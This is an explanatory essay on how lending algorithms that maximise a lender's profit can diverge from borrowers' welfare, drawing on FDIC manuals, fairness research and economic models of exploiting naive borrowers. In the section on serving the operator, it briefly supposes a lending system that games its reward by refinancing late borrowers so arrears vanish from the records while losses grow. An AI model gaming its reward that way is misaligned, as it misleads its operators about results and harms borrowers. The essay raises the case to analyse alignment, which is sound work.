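# When a lender's objective and its applicants' welfare diverge: algorithmic decisions about loans and other scarce goods

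## The lender's reward and the applicant's welfare

Algorithmic lending is the use of statistical models to decide who gets a loan, of what size and at what price. Banks have long scored applicants with tables of points. Online lenders now do this with machine learning, often with nobody reading the application. Upstart, a US marketplace that connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, says more than 90% of its loans need no human intervention on its side. Similar systems determine who sees a job advertisement and which patients get a place in a care programme.

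The organisation that runs such a system (the platform) wants it to maximise some quantity, called the platform reward, such as expected profit per loan. The system takes account of applicants' own aims only if the platform builds them in. The two sides' aims overlap a good deal, because a lender wants its money back and a borrower is usually better off repaying than defaulting. Repayment is still an imperfect proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the applicant's benefit, and it tends to fail for applicants on whom the decision is close.

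### From application to decision

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and supervises many banks, describes the routine in its manual for examiners of credit card lenders. The text of the chapter, *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), dates from March 2007, but the same steps are still recognisable at lenders that use far more elaborate models.

The lender starts with features, which are facts it holds about the applicant. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists credit reports, financial statements and transaction history among the inputs of current AI models, along with rent and utility payments for people who have no credit score. A model turns these features into a predictive score. To build the model, the lender takes a sample of past customers, labels each account good or bad by some rule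 (90 days behind on payments is a common definition of bad), and looks for the features that best separate the two groups. A raw score only ranks people, so the lender calibrates it by checking what share of past borrowers at each score defaulted and converting the score into a probability.

Under a threshold policy, the lender approves every applicant whose score is above a cut-off and refuses the rest, though some banks send borderline scores to a human reviewer. According to the FDIC, managers choose the cut-off by weighing the revenue a higher approval rate would add against the cost of the extra bad accounts, and they often consider marketing and customer service too. Months later, the records of which approved borrowers repaid and which defaulted become training data for the next model.

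That sum is the platform reward in its simplest form, and everything in it belongs to the lender. The manual's preceding chapter, the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), lists avoiding undue risk as a main task of underwriting, which protects the quality of the lender's portfolio. In an amended quarterly filing for June 2026, Upstart judged its personal loans against "target returns" set when the loans were made, and forecast that several batches from 2023 and 2024 would fall short. A target return concerns the cash a loan brings in, so a loan can meet it whether or not the borrower gained anything.

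Lenders sometimes consider more than safety when they rank people. The FDIC describes revenue scoring, in which a card issuer ranks new accounts by the revenue it expects from them in the first 12 months, using signs such as the balance a customer carries from month to month. Someone who pays off the card every month is a very safe borrower but may still rank low.

### What applicants want

People who apply for a loan want to be approved. Approval is easy to observe, and much of the argument about fair lending concerns who gets it. But most applicants want the money for some purpose, so they also want to be better off later than they would have been if refused. From here on, applicant welfare means how much better or worse off the decision leaves the applicant than the opposite decision would have. Applicants may also care about endorsement, meaning that they would still choose the loan on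 reflection, after living with the repayments.

Approval, benefit and endorsement do not always occur together, even in quite ordinary cases. A woman who borrows to repair the car that takes her to work may well get all three. A man who borrows at a high rate to cover a gambling debt gets approval and possibly nothing else. Another borrower defaults on the loan that paid for his father's funeral, damages his credit record, and would do the same again. Another comes out slightly ahead in money but wishes she had never signed because of the months of worry. A researcher who looked only at income, debts and credit scores would misjudge the last two cases.

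The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a study of lending in poorer and richer areas, considers the first two aims. It treats access to credit as a major concern of applicants in low- and moderate-income areas, and it counts default as a harm to them because it can lead to aggressive collections, court action and more trouble borrowing in future. Endorsement is harder to measure, because somebody has to ask the borrower and the answer may depend on when they ask.

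Welfare, as defined above, is a treatment effect, which is the difference the decision makes. Suppose two imaginary borrowers both repay in full, and the lender makes the same profit on each. The first ends the year 200 poorer than she began, but without the loan she would have lost her job and ended it 500 poorer, so the loan left her 300 better off. The second ends the year 200 richer but would have been 400 richer without the loan, so it left him 200 worse off.

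A lender's profit on a loan is, strictly speaking, a comparison with what it would have earned by refusing the applicant. Since a refused applicant brings in roughly nothing, the lender can read its profit from its accounts, and so can an outsider with access to them. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) used the records of about 80,000 personal loans at a US fintech company to compare the profit on loans to different groups of borrowers. Nobody could measure the loans' effect on the borrowers' welfare from the same records, because they don't include what would have happened to these people without the loans. The best way to estimate that effect is to assign approvals at random and compare the average welfare of approved and refused applicants.

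*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models both the lender's reward and the applicant's welfare. For each credit score x, u(x) is the lender's expected utility from approving an applicant, and Δ(x) is the expected change in the applicant's position, which in the main example is the change in credit score. Liu, Dean and colleagues assume that refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average, so Δ(x) is just the effect of approval. A footnote gives a more general version, in which Δ(x) is the effect of approval minus the effect of refusal. This version matters when refusal itself harms the applicant, for instance by sending them to a more expensive lender.

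### Two break-even points

In the simplest version of this model, the expected result of approving a loan, for either the lender or the applicant, is the average of that side's results from repayment and default, weighted by their probabilities. Each side has a break-even probability, the chance of repayment at which it expects neither to gain nor to lose from approval. The figures that follow are invented, and each gain or loss is relative to a refusal.

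Suppose a lender gains 20 on a loan of 100 if the borrower repays and loses the whole 100 if the borrower defaults. If the probability of repayment is p, the lender's expected gain is 20p − 100(1 − p), or 120p − 100, which is zero at p = 0.833. The borrower gains 30 by repaying, say, because the loan paid for a tool that brought in work, and loses 60 by defaulting, through fees and a damaged credit record. The borrower's expected gain is 30p − 60(1 − p), or 90p − 60, which is zero at p = 0.667.

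A lender that maximises profit will refuse every applicant whose repayment probability is below 0.833, including those between 0.667 and 0.833, who would have gained on average from a loan. If 100 applicants with a repayment probability of 0.75 received loans, 75 would gain 30 each and 25 would lose 60 each, a net gain of 750 for the group. The lender refuses them because it would lose 1,000 on those loans.

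If fees and collections transfer another 70 from each defaulter to the lender, a default costs the lender only 30 and the borrower 130. The lender's expected profit becomes 50p − 30, and its break-even point falls to 0.60. The borrower's expected gain becomes 160p − 130, and the break-even point rises to 0.8125. Applicants whose probability of repaying is between 0.60 and 0.8125 now receive loans that hurt them on average. If 100 people with a repayment probability of 0.70 borrow and 70 repay, the lender makes 500 and the borrowers together lose 1,800, although the 70 who repay come out ahead.

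| | Default costs the lender the full 100 | Lender collects 70 from each defaulter |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's result if repaid / if defaulted | +20 / −100 | +20 / −30 |
| Lender breaks even at | 0.833 | 0.60 |
| Borrower's result if repaid / if defaulted | +30 / −60 | +30 / −130 |
| Borrower breaks even at | 0.667 | 0.8125 |
| Who falls in the gap | People refused loans that would help them | People given loans that hurt them |

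So the gap between profit and welfare can produce too little lending or too much, and knowing that a lender maximises profit is not enough to tell which. The answer depends on who bears the cost of a default. In this example the 70 merely changes hands, and the combined result for lender and borrower is 210p − 160 in both columns, with a break-even point at 0.762. If collections took 36 from each defaulter rather than 70, the lender's cut-off and the borrower's would both sit at exactly that point, and the most profitable policy would also be the best one for applicants on average. (All of this holds the repayment probability fixed. Harsh collections might frighten some borrowers into repaying, or sink others who could have caught up.)

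The combined figure also limits the complaint about refusals. At a repayment probability of 0.80, the lender could break even by charging 25 instead of 20, and the borrower would still have an expected gain of 8, so some price would suit both. At 0.75 no such price exists, and the applicant would still want the loan on the original terms only because somebody else would be paying for part of it.

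The break-even probability of 0.833 in the first column is invented, but it is close to the 0.80 implied by the Philadelphia Fed's assumption that a lender needs four repaid loans to make up for one default. Liu and colleagues assume that lending is never profitable at a score where the applicant would lose by it, because a bank risks the sum it lent to earn only the interest. Given this assumption, they prove that a profit-maximising lender with no fairness constraint cannot make a group worse off on average. The proof is sound, but the assumption fails in the second column. For it to fail, a lender only has to recover much of its loss from the defaulter.

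They also show that if both u(x) and Δ(x) rise with the score, then for any given approval rate a threshold policy is best for both the lender and the applicants. This is because replacing an approved applicant with a refused one who has a higher score improves the expected result for both sides. The lender and applicants then agree on how to rank applicants and differ only on how many to approve. They no longer agree on the ranking if the most profitable customers are those who carry expensive balances, or if the people with the most to gain from a loan are not the safest ones.

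### What the lender's records leave out

A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay or default, so the lender observes repayment only for the people it approved, a problem known as selective labels. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system one hopes to improve.

The missing outcomes can determine which of two models is better. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, imagines a population in which outcomes are recorded for only 25% of people, half of them good and half bad. A model that predicts a good outcome for everyone and a model that predicts a bad one for everyone look equally accurate on those records, though either could be far worse than the other once the hidden outcomes are counted. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would have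 the same gap. An analyst can instead state how different the refused applicants might be and work out what follows. Suppose that 80% of approved applicants with certain features repay, which is odds of four to one, and that the odds for refused applicants with the same features could be up to twice as good or half as good. By Mansouri's formula, their repayment probability is then between 0.667 and 0.889. The lender's first cut-off of 0.833 falls inside that range, so the lender cannot tell from its records whether refusing these people was right, even by the standard of profit. The borrower's first break-even point is at the bottom of the range, so on those terms a loan would have benefited the applicants at almost any repayment probability within it.

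Lenders have rarely run experiments to find out how rejected applicants would have repaid. The FDIC considers it too costly, and potentially harmful, to approve people whom a bank would otherwise reject merely to improve a model. Banks instead use reject inference, guessing how these applicants would have performed and adding the guesses to the training data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check such methods against real outcomes because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower was in arrears for at least three consecutive months. Of the 39,579 applications that Monedo had accepted in the normal way, 39% went bad.

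Given the proportions of accepted and rejected applicants in that file, selection does not explain the whole difference between the two bad rates. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants had defaulted, the overall bad rate would have been 58%. The file probably holds too many accepted applications, since Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rates between 20% and 40%. At an acceptance rate of 30%, the two bad rates would roughly imply that the lender was right about most of the applicants it refused, because about 78% would have defaulted, but that it also turned away about 22% who would have repaid.

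A lender that tests its model only on accepted applicants will also overestimate the model's accuracy. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, where the true outcome for every applicant was available, a test on accepted applicants put the bad rate among future approvals at about 1.4%, but on a representative sample of applicants it was about 21%. A lender that approves too many people because of such a mistake eventually sees the losses and can correct itself. But if it wrongly refuses a whole class of applicants, it sees no losses from the error, and its next model will refuse them too.

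Loans that hurt the borrower but make money for the lender are hidden in a different way. They have labels, but the lender's accounts record them as profitable business, and most are repaid, so a model trained on those accounts will recommend more of them. Full information about repayment would not change that. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that one fintech platform approved every application for three weeks and so learned how all its applicants repay. But because the platform refused nobody during those weeks, it had no one to compare the borrowers with, and the experiment could not show whether the loans had helped them.

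## Economic arguments for why the two objectives separate

Economists have several explanations for why a lender's profit and its borrowers' welfare diverge. These explanations depend on different assumptions, and more than one can apply to the same loan.

### Harms the lender does not pay for

An externality is an effect on someone who did not agree to it and is not compensated for it. One example in *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) is a system that discriminates unfairly among loan applicants. The refused applicant is harmed, but the harm does not appear in the lender's accounts.

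Loans also affect people who never applied for one. Suppose a borrower already owes 1,000 to one lender, and a second lender offers her a loan on which it expects to make 20. If the extra debt raises the chance that she defaults on the first loan from 5% to 10%, and the first lender would recover nothing, the first lender loses another 50 on average. The second lender has no reason to subtract that 50 from its reward. Loans can also benefit outsiders, as when a small firm uses one to hire someone. The lender can't collect that benefit, so lenders will make too few such loans.

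The argument is weaker for harm to the borrower herself, since she agreed to the loan. If she understands how a default would harm her and can shop around, a lender with harsh collection methods has to charge her less or lose her business, so the harm also reduces the lender's profit. The argument therefore applies to borrowers only if they misjudge the harm or cannot borrow elsewhere.

### Revenue from borrowers' mistakes

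Late fees, penalty rates and rollovers (paying a fee to extend a loan) can bring in a lot of money from people who did not expect to pay them. Borrowers who foresee a fee treat it as part of the price, but a lender can raise the fee without deterring those who wrongly expect to avoid it.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) model this in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*. A borrower takes an amount c in period 0 and repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Seen from period 0, her gain is c − k(q) − k(r), where k is the burden of a repayment and grows faster than the repayment itself. In period 1, she multiplies the burden of the later payment by β, a number below one, and so prefers to put off more of the repayment. Economists call this present bias. In period 0, she expects this number to be β̂. If β̂ equals β, she predicts her present bias correctly, and Heidhues and Kőszegi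 call her sophisticated. If β̂ is higher than β, she is at least partly naive.

Lenders in the model compete until they make no profit, and in the basic version they know both numbers. Each borrower deals with a single lender, and nobody defaults. Heidhues and Kőszegi judge a borrower's welfare by her preferences in period 0.

A sophisticated borrower gets the best contract possible, with one repayment schedule that spreads the burden evenly. A naive borrower gets a choice of two schedules. The cheap one requires her to repay everything in period 1, and she expects to choose it. The expensive one lets her postpone a large part of the debt, and she ends up choosing it instead. The lender must design the contract so that she accepts it because of the cheap schedule, believes she will stick to that schedule, and later abandons it.

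Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let the burden of repaying x be x²/200, and let β be 0.5, which is a strong bias. The model's equations then give these contracts:

| | Sophisticated borrower, competing lenders | Naive borrower, competing lenders | Naive borrower, single lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | 200 | 300 | 150 |
| Repayment she expects | 100, then 100 | 173, then nothing | 173, then nothing |
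| Repayment she makes | 100, then 100 | 100, then 200 | 100, then 200 |
| Gain she expects | 100 | 150 | 0 |
| Gain she gets | 100 | 50 | −100 |
| Lender's profit | 0 | 0 | 150 |

In period 0, the naive borrower is sure she will pay 173 at once in period 1. When period 1 arrives, doing so feels as burdensome to her as paying 100 then and 200 later, so the slightest inducement makes her delay.

A rival could offer her the sophisticated borrower's contract, which would leave her twice as well off as the one she has. She would turn it down because it offers a gain of 100 and she expects 150 from the deceptive contract. Competition leaves her 150 better off than she would be with a single lender, because it forces lenders to return their profit as a larger loan. But the repayment schedules are the same in both markets, and so is the combined gain of borrower and lender, which is 50 when 100 was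 possible. In a later article, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2015) examine how participation in a competitive market is also distorted, partly because naive customers underestimate the total price.

In the basic model, any β̂ above 0.5, even 0.51, makes a borrower naive enough to produce the contract in the middle column. If lenders can't tell the two types apart, both sign the same contract, and lenders lose money on those who repay early and recover it from those who delay. Every borrower expects to repay early, so none would support a ban on large penalties for small delays. Such a ban would still raise total welfare in the model, provided the naive borrowers are not too naive. It would also reduce lending, which is a benefit in this model because naive borrowers had borrowed too much.

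The result requires a borrower who is present-biased and underestimates that bias. In a competitive market, a borrower who misjudges her future feelings but has no present bias loses nothing, and neither does one who is too pessimistic about her self-control. A borrower who could refinance cheaply in period 1 would also avoid the loss, unless the first lender charged her for leaving or she kept putting off the search. *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing* (Meier and Sprenger, 2010) provides some evidence of present bias among real borrowers. The study measured it with choices over real payments and matched the results to credit reports and tax returns. Present-biased people were more likely to have credit card debt and had more of it, after adjustment for disposable income and access to credit. This finding does not establish that they underestimated their bias, which the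 model also requires for borrowers to be harmed.

Better data could widen the gap between profit and customers' welfare by revealing who makes mistakes. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, give the example of a monopoly bank that sells accounts with overdrafts. Some customers overdraw $2 more than the others would at the same fee. If they make up a quarter of all customers and the bank can't identify them, its most profitable fee is 50 cents per dollar overdrawn. Suppose the bank then learns who they are. If they overdraw more because they value the convenience, the bank drops their overdraft fee to zero and charges them more for the account itself, and total welfare rises. If they overdraw more by mistake, they won't pay extra for the account, so the bank raises their overdraft fee to $2 per dollar. Each of them then loses $4 by having the account, up from $1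 before the bank could identify them.

Competition would lower the price of the account but leave the overdraft fee unchanged. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's version for credit, identifying naive borrowers lowers total welfare under a common assumption about preferences. But where the waste comes from careful customers going out of their way to avoid a charge, as with limits on mobile phone minutes, perfectly identifying both types of customer gives the highest total welfare. Heidhues and Kőszegi accept that there is limited direct evidence of firms targeting naive customers, but think firms probably do.

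### Proxies and short horizons

Repayment may be a fair guide to how much borrowers benefit, as long as nobody tries too hard to raise repayment. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, list this among the economic failures they expect when learning systems influence social outcomes.

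Suppose a lender starts collecting payments on the morning its borrowers receive their wages. Its repayment rate rises, but some borrowers now miss the rent after paying the lender, so the loan does them less good. A lender can also raise its repayment rate by favouring applicants with large savings, who may hardly need the loan. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a similar problem at a school that trains a model to predict whether extra help will get a student through an exam. The school maximises the number of passes, but its model does not account for how much each student gains from passing.

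A proxy does little damage if the lender can raise it only by choosing applicants who will do well, but it does more if there is an easier way to raise it, such as changing the collection date.

A lender can also measure the right thing for too short a time. The revenue scores that the FDIC describes cover the next 12 months, but a borrower may live with a bad credit record for years. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a common type of subprime mortgage, a home loan for people with weak credit, that began with low payments and soon reset to payments most borrowers would struggle to meet. A model trained on first-year arrears could rate such loans as safe because the higher payments began later. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's account, those payments pushed borrowers to refinance, and the penalty for paying off the old loan early made refinancing profitable for the lender.

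A short horizon matters only if the lender can exit before the losses arrive, for instance by selling the loan to an investor who does not foresee them. An investor who did foresee them would pay less for the loan, so the later defaults would still reduce what the lender earns.

### Market power and performative power

Better prediction creates gains, and market power affects who keeps them. Take the lender from the first numerical example, which gains 20 if a loan is repaid and loses 100 on a default, and a borrower who gains 30 or loses 60. Suppose a new model picks out applicants who repay with probability 0.90. At the old charge, the lender expects to make 8 on each of them and the borrower expects to gain 21. If rivals have the same model, they will undercut one another until the charge is about 11, when the lender expects to make nothing and the borrower expects to gain 29. A lender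 without rivals can instead raise the charge to about 43, at which point it expects to make the whole 29 and the borrower might as well not have applied. (This assumes that the higher charge does not itself cause defaults.)

Market power here affects who gains from the loan but not whether it is approved. If the lender had to charge everyone the same price, a high price would also drive away borrowers with less to gain.

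Competition between lenders does not always lower interest rates. Vives and Ye (2024), in *Information Technology and Lender Competition*, model two lenders at opposite ends of a line with entrepreneurs in between. Distance can mean geography or an unfamiliar industry, and distant borrowers are more expensive to monitor. If both lenders get better at collecting and processing information about all entrepreneurs, neither gains an advantage, so interest rates do not change and profits rise. Entrepreneurs still benefit because the lenders extend more credit. If the technology instead makes distance matter less, the two lenders become closer substitutes, and both rates and profits fall.

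Economists usually define market power in terms of price. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a platform can change the people who use it:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over every participant u in the population U. The data z(u) describe that person now, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the platform took action f, such as adopting a new scoring rule. The function dist measures how far apart the two are. For each action in the set F, the formula averages this distance over the population, and P is the largest average that any action can produce (strictly, the least upper bound of those averages). An investigator has to decide which data to include. For a lender, these might be applicants' card balances or the hours they spend gathering documents.

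A platform with little performative power can do little better than fit its model to the population it finds. A platform with a lot of it can also steer people towards behaviour that suits it. Hardt and colleagues limit how much a platform can gain by steering. They prove that a model fitted to past data has a loss at most 4LP above the lowest achievable, where P is the platform's performative power and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change.

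One of their examples can be restated in terms of credit scores. Suppose a lender wants to approve only people whose true score is at least 600. Applicants can pay to raise their recorded score without becoming any more likely to repay, and 10 extra points cost as much as the loan is worth to them. If the cut-off is 600, everyone with a true score of 590 or more gets approved. A lender that foresees this sets the cut-off at 610 and approves exactly the people it wanted. But an applicant with a true score of 600 must now spend as much as the loan is worth to her to reach the cut-off.

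In this kind of model, performative power depends on how much better the platform's offer is than the applicant's next best option. A monopolist has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person. Performative power falls to zero when two lenders offer identical loans and applicants always pick the better deal. The naive borrowers in the credit contract model pick the deal that looks better, even if it is worse, so competition does not protect them the way it protects applicants who always pick the better deal.

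Investigators can sometimes use existing studies to put a lower bound on performative power. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier estimate that moving a search advertisement from the second position to the first adds 0.0048 clicks per showing, about 21% of the second position's click rate. The same method might work for a website that ranks loan offers. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that the measure can be applied to what a platform could plausibly cause in the future or to the effect of something it has already done. High performative power is only a reason to investigate, as Hardt and colleagues say, because it isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a lender might use it to get applicants to pay down expensive debts.

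### Reasons for a lender to care how borrowers do

A lender that keeps its loans instead of selling them, and recovers little from defaulters, has a strong reason to avoid loans that borrowers are likely to default on. This incentive protects borrowers from a good deal of harm even without regulation or goodwill, but it does not protect them from loans that they repay in full and would have been better off without.

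Lenders may also do things that help borrowers succeed. In Vives and Ye's model, monitoring keeps entrepreneurs from shirking, which lets them borrow more. The lender monitors because it has a stake in the project. Competition at first improves welfare by leaving more of the project's return to the entrepreneur, who is then less tempted to shirk. Past some point, rates are so low that the lender has little reason to monitor. It lends less, and welfare falls. A borrower can therefore be better off with a lender that makes a decent profit on her, at least when the lender's efforts affect how well she does.

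Repeat business is another reason for restraint. Suppose a lender can take an extra 30 in fees from a customer whose future loans are worth 100 to it today. The fees are profitable only if they raise her chance of leaving by less than 30 percentage points, so a patient lender with alert customers would often forgo them. But the customer has to notice the fees and have another lender to go to. Returning customers are also not always satisfied. Someone who keeps rolling over a loan because she can't repay it looks loyal in the lender's data. Heidhues and Kőszegi mention "loan flipping", in which creditors repeatedly refinance the same borrower.

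Reputation extends this pressure to prospective customers. It should work fairly well against surprise charges or abusive collectors, because borrowers can tell one another about them. It works less well for the effect of the loan itself, because no borrower sees how she would have done without it. A wrongly refused applicant can complain, but she can't prove that she would have repaid.

Of these replies, competition has the best theoretical support. Even in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, borrowers who can predict their own behaviour get the best possible contract when lenders know their type. Real borrowers may also learn from experience, and many seem wary of contract offers in general, which the model leaves out. But learning does not always help, because a borrower who has become more pessimistic may accept a worse deal to control her own behaviour and then fail to stick to it. Gabaix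 and Laibson, whom Heidhues and Kőszegi cite, also found that competing firms may have no incentive to educate naive customers, because firms make their money on naive customers and lose it on sophisticated ones.

These replies are convincing when a borrower has several offers and can predict the charges, and the lender will bear the loss if she defaults. They are much less convincing when she has only one offer and it carries a fee she does not expect to pay.

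### Serving the operator and serving everyone affected

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to, but work on it often leaves open whose goals those are. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with society's and takes account of everyone it affects. If a lender wants profit and its system finds the most profitable loans, the system is directly aligned. It may still be socially misaligned, because some of those loans hurt borrowers.

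The same behaviour can be a failure of either direct or social alignment, depending on what the operator wanted. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a man builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it increases political polarisation, and keeps running it anyway. They call this a failure of social alignment. In another version, he is dismayed by the result, and the failure is one of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. A lender that wanted to help its borrowers but told its system to maximise repayment has made the same mistake, and a better objective might fix it. A lender that wanted only profit has no reason of its own to change the system, so any change will probably have to come from outside, through law, social norms or the market.

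A system games its reward when it scores well without delivering what the operator meant the score to measure, which is different from both cases above. Suppose a lender rewards its system for keeping arrears low, and the system learns to offer every late borrower a new loan to pay off the old one. Arrears disappear from the records while losses build up, so the system fails the lender. An engineer could fix this by rewarding the cash that borrowers eventually pay, minus the sums lent, but the repaired system might become very good at finding people who will pay large fees by mistake.

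Social alignment is harder to specify than profit. Korinek and Balwit point to Arrow's proof that no general method, short of letting one person decide everything, turns individual preferences into a complete and rational ranking for society. They ask only that a system respect the choices on which people broadly agree. It may cause some harm to others, as long as it strikes the balance that society would choose. Most people would presumably object to a loan that leaves both sides worse off. The standard gives less guidance on how much profit, or how much wider access to credit, would justify a given amount of harm to borrowers.

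Rosenfeld and Xu want machine learning researchers to treat welfare as a core principle, alongside established concerns such as whether a model works on new data. They write the welfare of a policy π as

welfare(π; w) = E[w(x) u(x, y; π)]

where u is what a person with features x and outcome y gains under the policy, and w is the weight that a decision-maker gives to that person. Ordinary training for accuracy is a special case, in which everyone gains one unit from a correct prediction and nothing from an incorrect one, and everyone has the same weight. Applied to loans, it treats a needless refusal and a ruinous approval as equally bad.

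Rosenfeld and Xu accept that commercial platforms will pursue profit, so they let a "social planner", who could be a manager or a government, choose how to weight profit against welfare. Machine learning would be used to give the planner policies along the Pareto frontier, where neither profit nor welfare can rise without the other falling. One objection is that better prediction may eventually make all this unnecessary. They reply that loans and jobs will remain scarce however accurate the predictions are. They concede the objection that welfare is subjective and requires comparing one person's gain with another's. In practice, applicants who know that need counts in their favour also have a reason to exaggerate it.

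The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. For loans, the hardest part of the formula to fill in is u, the borrower's gain, which lenders' records do not contain. A lender that adopted the objective now would have to use another proxy for u.

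## Models of who gets approved under each objective

A modeller can assume a value for the borrower's gain and work out whom each objective would approve. Suppose 100 applicants fall into five bands of 20, with repayment probabilities (p) of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. On the first terms in the earlier example, where a default costs the lender the full 100, the lender expects to make 120p − 100 on each loan and the borrower expects to gain 90p − 60. In the 0.9 band, that is 8 for the lender and 21 for the borrower. In the 0.8 band, the lender expects to lose 4 and the borrower to gain 12. In the 0.7 band, the lender expects to lose 16 and the borrower to gain 3, and in the two lowest bands both expect to lose.

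The table gives running totals as the lender works down from the safest band. The last two columns do the same for a lender that collects 70 from each defaulter.

| Bands approved | Lender's profit | Applicants' welfare | Profit if lender collects 70 | Welfare if lender collects 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 only | 160 | 420 | 300 | 280 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 80 | 660 | 500 | 240 |
| Down to 0.7 | −240 | 720 | 600 | −120 |
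| Down to 0.6 | −800 | 600 | 600 | −800 |
| Everyone | −1,600 | 300 | 500 | −1,800 |

On the first terms, a lender that wants profit stops after the 0.9 band, but applicants as a whole would do best if it lent down to the 0.7 band, where the lender would lose 240. A lender that collects from defaulters profits most by lending down to the 0.7 band (adding the 0.6 band wouldn't change its profit), but its applicants would do best if it stopped after the 0.9 band.

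### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot figures like those in the welfare columns as an outcome curve, which shows the average change in applicants' welfare against the share approved. On the first terms, the average change is 4.2 per applicant when the lender approves 20% of them, peaks at 7.2 when it approves 60%, and falls to 3.0 when it approves everyone. The curve's slope at any point is the expected gain of the next applicant in line. As long as riskier applicants gain less, the slope keeps falling, so the curve has a single peak.

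Liu and colleagues compare other policies with the most profitable approval rate, which is one point on the curve. A policy causes relative harm if the group does worse than it would under profit maximisation. In the example, over-lending causes relative harm only if the lender approves more than 92% of applicants. A policy causes active harm if the average change is below zero, meaning the group would have been better off with no loans. Over-lending can't cause active harm to these 100 applicants on the first terms, because even approving all of them leaves them 300 ahead.

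Liu and colleagues assume that profitable loans also help the borrower on average. Under that assumption, maximising profit causes no active harm, because the total effect on applicants is a sum of expected gains. If repayment and default each have fixed results, the assumption means that the lender's loss from a default, divided by its gain from a repayment, is larger than the same ratio for the borrower. On the first terms, the ratio is 5 for the lender and 2 for the borrower. If the lender collects 70 from each defaulter, the ratios become 1.5 and 4.3, and the most profitable policy leaves applicants 120 worse off in total, or 800 worse off if the lender includes the 0.6 band, on which it breaks even.

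Even where the result holds, it holds only on average, and about two of the 20 borrowers in the 0.9 band will still default and lose 60 each. It also compares profit maximisation with no lending rather than with the best policy available. Under the first loan terms, the lender's choice gives applicants 420 when 720 was possible.

### Equal approval rates and equal opportunity

A regulator who cannot measure welfare might impose a fairness rule instead. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, and equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates among those who would repay. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can improve a disadvantaged group's position, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

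Suppose the 100 applicants above belong to a minority, and the lender also has 900 majority applicants, 540 with a repayment probability of 0.9 and 360 with one of 0.5. On the first terms, the lender would approve 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Demographic parity requires it to close that gap. Cutting the majority's approval rate by one percentage point would turn away nine good customers and lose 72 in profit. Raising the minority's rate by one point would add one loan, which loses 4 or 16. The lender therefore raises the minority's rate to 60%, and the minority's total welfare rises from 420 to 720, the peak of the curve.

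Now suppose that 20 of the minority are in the 0.9 band and the other 80 are in the 0.5 band. The lender loses 40 on each extra loan, which is still cheaper than turning away nine good customers, so it again approves 60% of the minority. But the 40 extra borrowers each expect to lose 15, so the minority's total falls from 420 to −180.

The sizes of the groups matter too. If the majority had only 100 applicants, in the same proportions, lowering their approval rate by one percentage point would cost the lender 8. With the minority unchanged, the lender would then approve 40% of each group, partly by turning away 20 majority applicants who each had a 0.9 chance of repaying.

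Equality of opportunity is often the more cautious rule. Liu and colleagues consider two groups with the same score distribution, except that one group's is shifted down by a fixed amount. Under some further conditions, demographic parity causes active harm for a range of group sizes at which equality of opportunity improves the lower group's position. They also find settings where the reverse happens, and conclude that no general rule determines which is better.

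Equality of opportunity can reduce lending to the group it is supposed to protect. Suppose one group of 100 has 30 applicants with a repayment probability of 0.9 and 70 with one of 0.1, while another group of 100 has 50 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.8. A lender that maximises profit on the first terms approves 30 from the first group and 50 from the second. It therefore approves 79% of the first group's expected repayers but only 53% of the second group's. The cheapest way to equalise these shares is to refuse 10 more people from the first group, all with a 0.9 chance of repaying. This costs the lender 80, whereas lending to more of the second group would cost about 113. The first group's welfare falls from 630 to 420. Demographic parity cannot have this effect, because it never lowers the approval rate of the group whose rate is already lower.

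Liu and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They used the distributions of scores among black and white people, set the black share of applicants at 18%, and estimated the chance of repayment at each score from the share of people who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. They assumed that repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so the expected change in score is zero when the probability of repayment is 0.667.

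In one version, the bank lost four times as much from a default as it gained from a repayment. Demographic parity then led the bank to lend to so many black applicants that their average score fell, while profit maximisation and equality of opportunity both raised it by similar amounts. When a default lost the bank ten times what a repayment gained, none of the policies caused active harm. The bank was stricter and approved fewer white applicants, so parity did not require it to approve as many black ones.

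The experiment shows that demographic parity could cause harm with a realistic distribution of scores, but not that it has. The loans were simulated, and the score changes of +75 and −150 are assumptions. A credit score is also a forecast of risk made for lenders, so a higher score makes later borrowing easier, but that is only part of an applicant's welfare.

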